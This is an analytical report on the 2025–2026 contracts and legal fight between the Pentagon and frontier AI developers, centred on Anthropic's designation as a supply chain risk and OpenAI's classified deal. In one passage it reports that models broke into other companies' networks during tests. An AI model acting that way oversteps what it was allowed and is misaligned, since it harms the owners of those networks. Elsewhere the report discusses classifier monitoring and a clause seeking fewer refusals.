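The briefings on missions and threats were meant "to inform development / release of technologies", which bears directly on a pause. A company that regularly hears what the military needs, and against which enemy, has a reason to build it and release it soon. The phrase does not oblige a company to do so, and one that stopped training new models would not obviously breach its promise to provide its best one. Judging by the public text, the pressure to keep developing would come more from the relationship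 with the military than from the contract terms.

Much of what the contracts bought is not public. The Pentagon added deliverables as the project went on, and the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. There is also some doubt about the final text of OpenAI's contract as amended in early 2026. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed one version as the signed text, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not the final version. The information-sharing terms are more certain, because they appear in all four companies' agreements and are consistent with Anthropic's own announcement of July 2025.

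### Whether the exchange makes military AI safer

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to show for the first time how far frontier developers collaborate with the Pentagon. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also argued that the collaboration casts doubt on the companies' stated limits, because they spoke of firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts that mention autonomous systems.

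Her point about closeness is well supported, but her point about red lines is less so. "Autonomous systems" covers unarmed drones and supply vehicles as well as weapons, and Anthropic's stated objection was to fully autonomous weapons. A company could therefore work on autonomous systems and refuse to work on fully autonomous weapons without contradicting itself. The passages that The Intercept quotes do not show which systems the companies worked on, or how close the work came to targeting.

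Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized OpenAI's change of policy in January 2024, objected to the risk forecasting. She told The Intercept that the developers' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. In her view, a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the dangers of its own product, and independent assessors should do it instead. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such companies were fit to design the safeguards.

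The case for the exchange is that a military using these models needs to know how they fail, and the developers know the most about that. Anthropic said that sharing technical insights, performance data and feedback would speed up responsible adoption, and that it would help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, made a similar argument, although he had no product to sell. He told DefenseScoop that confidence in a model comes from both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself. He wanted the Pentagon to promise to work closely with the four companies on testing, and was disappointed that it mentioned only "risk management practices" in its statement.

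Despite their differences, Shanahan and Khlaaf both want the government to have evidence that does not come from the seller. There was little sign of such evidence in the summer of 2025. The CDAO would not say whether or how it had vetted the models before the awards, only that it would assess opportunities and risks during the prototyping. Khlaaf thought the contracts had come too quickly for proper testing, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. She also warned that if a company trains a model on sensitive military data, an outsider who can query the model may be able to extract some of that data.

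Shanahan also asked whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government examine a model far more thoroughly than asking it questions does. Anthropic answered that it does not share them. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Developers have good reasons to refuse, including the risk of theft, but without the weights the Pentagon has to rely on the company for part of what it knows about a model.

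The exchange probably makes some military uses safer than if the Pentagon bought the same models and learned nothing about them, though that is a lower standard than Khlaaf's. Six months after Trump revoked the requirement to report the largest training runs, these contracts gave the Pentagon private information about upcoming models from four of the five main frontier developers. But the officials who receive it are also customers waiting for the next model, and the published terms set no level of danger at which anyone has to act.

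### Executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives into the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels, in a new unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. They were to advise the Army part-time on technology while keeping their civilian jobs.

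DefenseScoop noted that Weil joined only a few days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement. The timing is poor evidence of favoritism, because the CDAO, not the Army, made the award and gave three competitors the same terms within a month.

Detachment 201 gives the government no legal authority over a developer that wants to pause. A reserve officer must follow lawful orders while on duty, but the Army cannot use his rank to direct what his company trains or sells. The detachment would instead influence the executives' judgment. An executive who spends part of the year helping the Army adopt AI may find it harder to support withdrawing a model that soldiers use. But he would also be well placed to explain to generals why a model is not ready. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

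Defense officials have also moved the other way, into permanent roles at OpenAI. Mulligan was chief of staff to the secretary of the Army before she joined the company. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, the customer for the $3.5 million agreement. Poulson asked OpenAI what it had done to manage any conflict of interest over that contract, and the company did not reply.

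## December 2025 to March 2026: the dispute over "any lawful use"

Five months after announcing its prototype contracts, the Pentagon began offering commercial AI models to its whole workforce. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", which would prevent suppliers from setting their own limits on how their models were used. Anthropic, whose Claude models were then the only frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks, insisted on two exceptions. By the end of February President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks.

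### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and every tool on the site met the standard for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said there was "no prize for second place" in the global AI race (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). He planned to take the models to higher classification levels next (DefenseScoop, 2025).

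Hegseth told the workforce by email that he expected everyone to log in, learn the tool and make it part of their work immediately. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the Pentagon later added models from OpenAI and xAI.

Michael told reporters that more than 1.2 million people had used the site by 19 February 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*. They were doing research, drafting documents, building spreadsheets and writing job descriptions, which he described as a very basic level of use. The figure includes people who tried the site once and never came back. It shows that access spread quickly in two months, but it is not much evidence of dependence, since an office that lost Gemini could go back to writing job descriptions without it.

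### Hegseth's January strategy

Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that the Pentagon issued on 9 January, and a speech Hegseth gave on 12 January. The AI strategy, addressed to the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026), affected frontier developers most. In it Hegseth called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and set up seven projects to show how fast the department could move. One was GenAI.mil, now intended for all classification levels. Another would develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

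Hegseth told the CDAO, the office behind the 2025 prototype contracts, to get suppliers' latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. A developer that stopped training new models would not miss the deadline, because the 30 days run from the release. But it would soon be selling models "months or years old", which Hegseth said the department could not work with.

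He also told officials to remove "blockers", which he said included testing and evaluation, security approvals, contracting rules and limits on data sharing. He told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, that could include Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons and the department's responsible AI guidelines, because both are internal policy.

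In the strategy, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Readers who follow AI safety will take "alignment" to mean whether a model does what people intend. Hegseth may only have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, since the surrounding passage is about speed of adoption.

The instruction on contracts appears under the heading of "responsible AI". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers he wanted to eliminate.

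Hegseth took one precaution against depending on a single developer. He told program managers to build systems from interchangeable parts, so that they could replace a component as quickly as the commercial market produced a better one.

### From 25 pages of terms to two exceptions

Claude was already doing more sensitive work than anything on GenAI.mil. The best record of that work and of the dispute is the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in March in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought. The order relies heavily on statements by Anthropic's staff, though the government left many of them unchallenged.

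US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that could analyze top secret documents and had fewer restrictions than the civilian one. Claude Gov's usage policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not appear to object at the time, and one of its agencies gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

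Michael objected to the terms on Claude's use after he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the terms ran to 25 pages, included a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes, and in his view belonged in a contract with an insurance company. He set out to renegotiate with all the developers. That fall, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use every version of Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic eventually agreed, except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

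Anthropic had conceded a great deal by then. In 2024, when it first made exceptions for government agencies, it kept its ban on designing or using weapons. By February 2026 it was prepared to support every lawful national security use except two, and the public dispute was over those two.

Michael tested those items against hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base while its troops are asleep, and only an AI-guided laser can react in time. He said Anthropic's negotiators granted an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He said the negotiators agreed that this might also be an exception but told him to call each time he needed one. He later dated the exchange to a meeting on 4 December 2025. Anthropic called his account "patently false" and told the court that it had offered contract language disclaiming any role in the military's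 decisions.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the phone call, but if anyone did propose it, the idea was plainly unworkable. Both examples concern defenses against incoming weapons, though, and Directive 3000.09 makes special allowance for some defenses of that kind, so the two sides could probably have written a standing exception. It is harder to address Michael's more general complaint that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need.

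### The Venezuela operation

US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Caracas in January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Axios then reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir with concerns about how the military had used the model (cited in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Cost of Conscience*, 2026).

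Michael called this the real "trigger point" in the negotiations. He said that a senior Anthropic executive tried to get classified information out of Palantir and implied that Anthropic might withdraw its software, or add a restriction, if it disapproved of an operation, and that a worried Palantir executive told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied this and said it had raised only routine technical matters with its partners. According to Reuters, it also said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. The court observed that Michael named no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use in question.

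Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that she did not see why a question from Anthropic should upset anyone. She said the technology fails in unpredictable ways, so a supplier might well ask what the customer is trying to do in order to help them do it safely. But an officer in the middle of an operation could hear the same question as a warning that the software might not be available next time.

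### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon's case was mainly about who should set the limits. Michael said that Congress passes laws on surveillance, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He called it "not democratic" for a company to add rules of its own, because this gives it a power over the military that no voter gave it. On this view, an AI developer should have no more say over lawful missions than a truck manufacturer. A senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the military was responsible for using the tools legally.

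The other part of the case was that a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and cannot know this if the supplier interprets vague terms as events unfold. After the break, Michael took this further. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that he objected on CNBC to a supplier's policy preferences being "baked into the model" through the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to describe Claude's values. He also warned, according to Fortune (2026), that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military.

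There is little evidence for this last fear. Anthropic's head of public sector work testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude running on an isolated classified system, and Michael did not dispute this. But Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, which gave it leverage over a department that wanted every new model within 30 days. A developer's pause would involve the same kind of leverage.

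Michael also said that he had compromised. According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, the Pentagon offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own policies on autonomous weapons, and it invited Anthropic onto its AI ethics board. When CBS asked why the Pentagon would not write down the two prohibitions, Michael replied that law and policy already barred both uses, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He added that the department had to prepare for what China was doing and would never promise a company in writing not to defend the country.

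These answers are hard to reconcile. If existing rules already barred both uses, a written promise would hardly have restricted the Pentagon further. The rules could not be as firm as he suggested if the Pentagon also needed freedom to respond to China. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Michael also told Pirate Wires that he wanted autonomous capabilities, for instance in Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would need to destroy missiles from orbit faster than people can react.

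### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because of the limits of current technology. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) defined them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. But he considered current models too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and a danger to American troops and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the technology's reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. This part of Anthropic's position is similar to a manufacturer's routine refusal to approve a product for a use it believes the product will fail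 at.

In his objection to mass surveillance, Amodei argued that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may disclose little, but a capable model could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at a scale human analysts could not manage. If Amodei is right, the government could promise to obey the law and still do much of what worried him, which weakens Michael's reply that Congress had already dealt with the matter.

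Michael replied that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet at enormous scale. That is a fair point about consistency, though a company cannot arrest or prosecute the people in its data. He also said that surveillance of Americans was the job of other agencies, not the Pentagon.

Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he promised to help it switch without disrupting operations. He also said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon's democratic argument is a good reason why it need not accept a supplier's limits, but it is much weaker as a reason to make the supplier sell without them. The court found that both sides agreed the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude.

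### The ultimatum and the break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also said the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. The government did not rebut this account in court.

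Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one labeled Anthropic a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They contradict each other less than he suggested, because a government can sensibly believe that a product is essential and its maker unreliable. But the remedies conflict, since one would remove Claude from military systems and the other would force Anthropic to keep supplying it.

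Michael would not confirm the threat to use the act, but he told CBS News that "no company is going to take out any software" in use at the department until the department had an alternative. This statement bears more directly on a developer's pause than anything else officials said in public that month. It implies that a developer could not withdraw a deployed model on its own timetable, whatever its reasons, but not that it would have to keep training new ones.

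On 26 February Anthropic rejected new contract language that the Pentagon had sent overnight. An Anthropic spokesperson said the wording made "virtually no progress" and included legalese that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei wrote the same day that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said it would continue to provide its services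 for up to six months.

Hegseth added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and hosts Claude. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that he had no power to impose such a ban, and a government lawyer later conceded in court that his statement of it had no legal effect. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) said that the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Courts have since struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations and upheld the other.

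Anthropic could afford to lose the government's business. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the company had expected several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, while its total revenue was running at $14 billion a year by 12 February. Hegseth's wider ban was a far greater threat because it could have scared off commercial customers and the cloud companies Anthropic relies on.

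The military kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify possible targets, Fortune reported in early March. Amodei offered the models at nominal cost for as long as the transition required. When Bloomberg later asked him whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon was not locked in to Claude, since it set a date for removing it, but also that it could not easily do without it, since it asked for so long.

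### What OpenAI agreed to

Late that Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility in the use of force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). On 2 March, it added stronger terms on surveillance.

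The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three red lines, two of them the same as Anthropic's. The contract words them as follows.

| OpenAI's stated limit | Wording in the contract | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directing autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Any case in which none of those requires human control |
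| Mass domestic surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with commercially bought data | Collection that is not intentional |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same rules | Decisions for which those rules do not require approval |

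The terms on weapons and automated decisions mostly repeat the rules the Pentagon already had to follow. The later surveillance clause goes further by naming commercially bought data, which was Amodei's example of something lawful but dangerous. OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained in writing much of what Anthropic had wanted on that point. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

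OpenAI says the contract holds the government to today's laws and policies even if they change. The published passage gives a date for only one department policy, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which it cites for a testing requirement. The phrase about where policy "requires human control" has no date, so if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, it could argue that the limit had loosened too.

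OpenAI relies more on technical enforcement than on the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI controls, which includes classifiers, programs that check how people use a model. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected or for a model in a data center that picks targets for others to strike.

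OpenAI claimed that its guardrails were better than those in Anthropic's original contract, and said other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. He writes that Claude Gov had its own classifiers, engineers who could monitor queries, and red lines written into the contract, though he doesn't know whether the contract guaranteed the monitoring.

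The Pentagon accepted these arrangements from OpenAI on the same day that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto. This is odd, because a company that runs the filters can block a request in practice, whereas Anthropic had no access to a copy of its model on an isolated network. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI accepted the phrase about lawful purposes and tied most of its limits to existing rules, while Anthropic asked for exceptions to what the law allows. The court was harsher, inferring that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It opposed the supply chain designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

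OpenAI also agreed to provide staff, saying that engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Under a contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, these engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each region. The engineers could notice misuse that OpenAI would miss from a distance. But OpenAI's staff would also become part of the daily work of units that rely on the model, which would make withdrawing it harder. The government redacted the document's whole section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot check how much authority the engineers have.

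Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". Some users uninstalled ChatGPT, while Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, as Harris and Cho note. On 6 March protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol. An app ranking reflects a burst of sympathy and is weak evidence of lasting revenue, but it does suggest that a developer can gain as well as lose customers by refusing the Pentagon.

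### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

In September 2026 The Intercept reported that a contract document released by the government included a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a request. The document, labeled P00003, expands the 2025 prototype agreement. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day, three weeks before Altman's announcement.

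OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny ever agreeing to the clause. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the executed contract did not contain it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the released files had somehow been mixed up with the executed contract.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The government lawyer withdrew the confirmation of the text hours after giving it, once The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. These facts give some reason to doubt the denial, but it is still plausible. Negotiators often change a text while keeping its number, and an agency that releases hundreds of pages can easily include the wrong version. Only the unredacted, executed contract would settle the question.

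In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for the clause. It may have had a legitimate reason, because a model trained for the public may refuse ordinary military questions about explosives or enemy positions, and Michael had said openly that he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". But OpenAI's assurances rest largely on its models and filters refusing prohibited requests. A contractual target for fewer refusals would have given the company a reason to weaken the safeguard it relied on most.

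## March to December 2026: court rulings and the replacement of Claude

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes in March 2026, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won one case in August but lost the other in September, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. By then other developers' models had replaced Claude in most of its classified work, although the military had kept using Claude during the war with Iran.

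### What the two statutes require

Only the Pentagon can use the first statute, section 3252 of title 10. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Civilian agencies can also use the second, section 4713 of title 41, which Congress passed as part of the *SECURE Technology Act* of 2018. The table compares the statutes' terms, from the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* and *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

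| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| **Risk the official must find** | That "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | That "any person" may do such things, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
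| **Other findings** | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| **Notice to the company** | None required by the statute | Notice, then 30 days to respond; the agency may postpone this in an urgent case |
| **Notice to Congress** | Required, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | The same, but the agency may postpone it in an urgent case |
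| **Products covered** | Technology for national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services |

Both statutes let officials exclude a company from a purchase and tell contractors not to use it as a subcontractor. Neither bars contractors from dealing with the company in their other business, so the government could not defend Hegseth's announcement of a wider ban. The statutes also do not let the government force a company to sell to it.

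In an urgent case under section 4713, an agency can decide first and hear from the company afterwards. It has to act within 60 days of its decision, then give notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this procedure. Clearinghouse's litigation database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, shows that Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration by 4 June, and the designation stayed in place.

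### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the section 3252 case in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March blocking the designation, Hegseth's announcement and Trump's order to federal agencies. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers, provided it did so lawfully. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, then restored Claude to its list of approved products, according to Harris and Cho. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

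On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and permanently barred the government from enforcing the designation and Hegseth's wider ban. She rejected a claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

The government based its justification on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation. By August the government had largely dropped this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin held that distrust did not make Anthropic an adversary. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as planting malicious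 code, not open disputes over contract terms. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures before he told Congress that none was available.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin thought the history suggested otherwise. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

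That email undermines the claim that officials feared sabotage, but it doesn't establish their motive. They may have used the designation to force a better deal, without caring much what Anthropic said in public. Lin's reading has better support in the announcements, where Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's attitude and ideology at length. Even if officials wanted a better deal, the designation would be no more lawful, because the statute requires it to be necessary for national security.

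Lin's last main finding was that the government, having shown no emergency, owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. Most companies that Congress had in mind in 2010 were foreign and had no right to due process, but Anthropic is American and does substantial federal business.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the designation while they heard the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. They still thought Anthropic would likely suffer some irreparable harm, and they promised to move quickly on what they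 called "novel and difficult questions" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

The judges used Amodei's own statements against him when assessing the size of the harm, according to passages reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. They cited his public assurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of Anthropic's customers, and his message to staff that the public saw the company as heroes.

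The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in an opinion by Katsas. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, sets out the court's reasoning and the firm's objections to it. Anthropic had argued that a company must act maliciously to count as a risk. The majority disagreed because section 4713 covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product and does not say the person must mean harm.

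The majority then had to identify something that Anthropic could manipulate. The government had abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with Claude Gov after installation. The majority held that Anthropic's training of the model and theoretical ability to send updates were enough. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for the government, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. The main such incident in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version.

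This point about influence applies to every frontier developer, and in practice Anthropic had less influence than most. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not change, so any change requires Anthropic to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring program in Claude Gov records. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its models for the Pentagon behind filters that it controls. If influence alone made a supplier a risk, OpenAI would be at least as great a risk. Anthropic differed because it disagreed with the Pentagon, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority treated the company's doubts about the "AI-first" strategy as significant.

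The decision is easier to defend as a ruling on who should judge the risk. An official who distrusts a supplier's next model does not have to wait for proof of tampering before choosing another supplier, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess his prediction about the model in wartime. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without the designation, which added the power to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work.

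On procedure, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, and it noted that Anthropic eventually got to respond. On free speech, it found "no causal connection" between the company's public statements and the designation, which it saw as a response to the failed negotiations.

Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness by Anthropic and called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Clearinghouse summarizes her dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing a "not", because that argument would have been a reason to join the majority.

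The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because only one of the statutes requires an adversary. But their conclusions about why the government acted conflict, since both courts were judging the same officials' conduct in the same dispute.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. It repeated its claim that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. It also argued that the majority had extended a law meant for hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to any government contractor, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Romanian newspaper Adevărul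 in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of new uncertainty for contractors.

The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases, but this petition may have a better chance than most. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points to the dissent, the conflict with Lin's ruling and the novelty of the issues. Morse (2026) notes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, and thinks a rehearing is likely. No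 decision had been reported by early December.

The designation therefore remained in force. Contractors whose contracts include the standard section 4713 clauses may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to. It is unclear how far these requirements extend to a contractor's general office work, so a cautious company might well drop Claude altogether.

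### How long the replacement took

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's 27 February order to stop using it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause work that used Claude.

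Trump and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove them from all systems and networks. Lin's March injunction did not stop the removal, because the section 4713 designation remained in force and the injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the break |
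|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude; OpenAI announces its classified agreement | 0 |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days | 6 |
| About 1 May | xAI, Google and six other companies have agreements for classified systems | 63 |
| 27 August | Trump's six months end | 181 |
| 1 September | The 180 days end | 186 |
| 10 September | Michael reports about 90% of the move complete | 195 |
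| 30 September | Michael's target for the rest | 215 |

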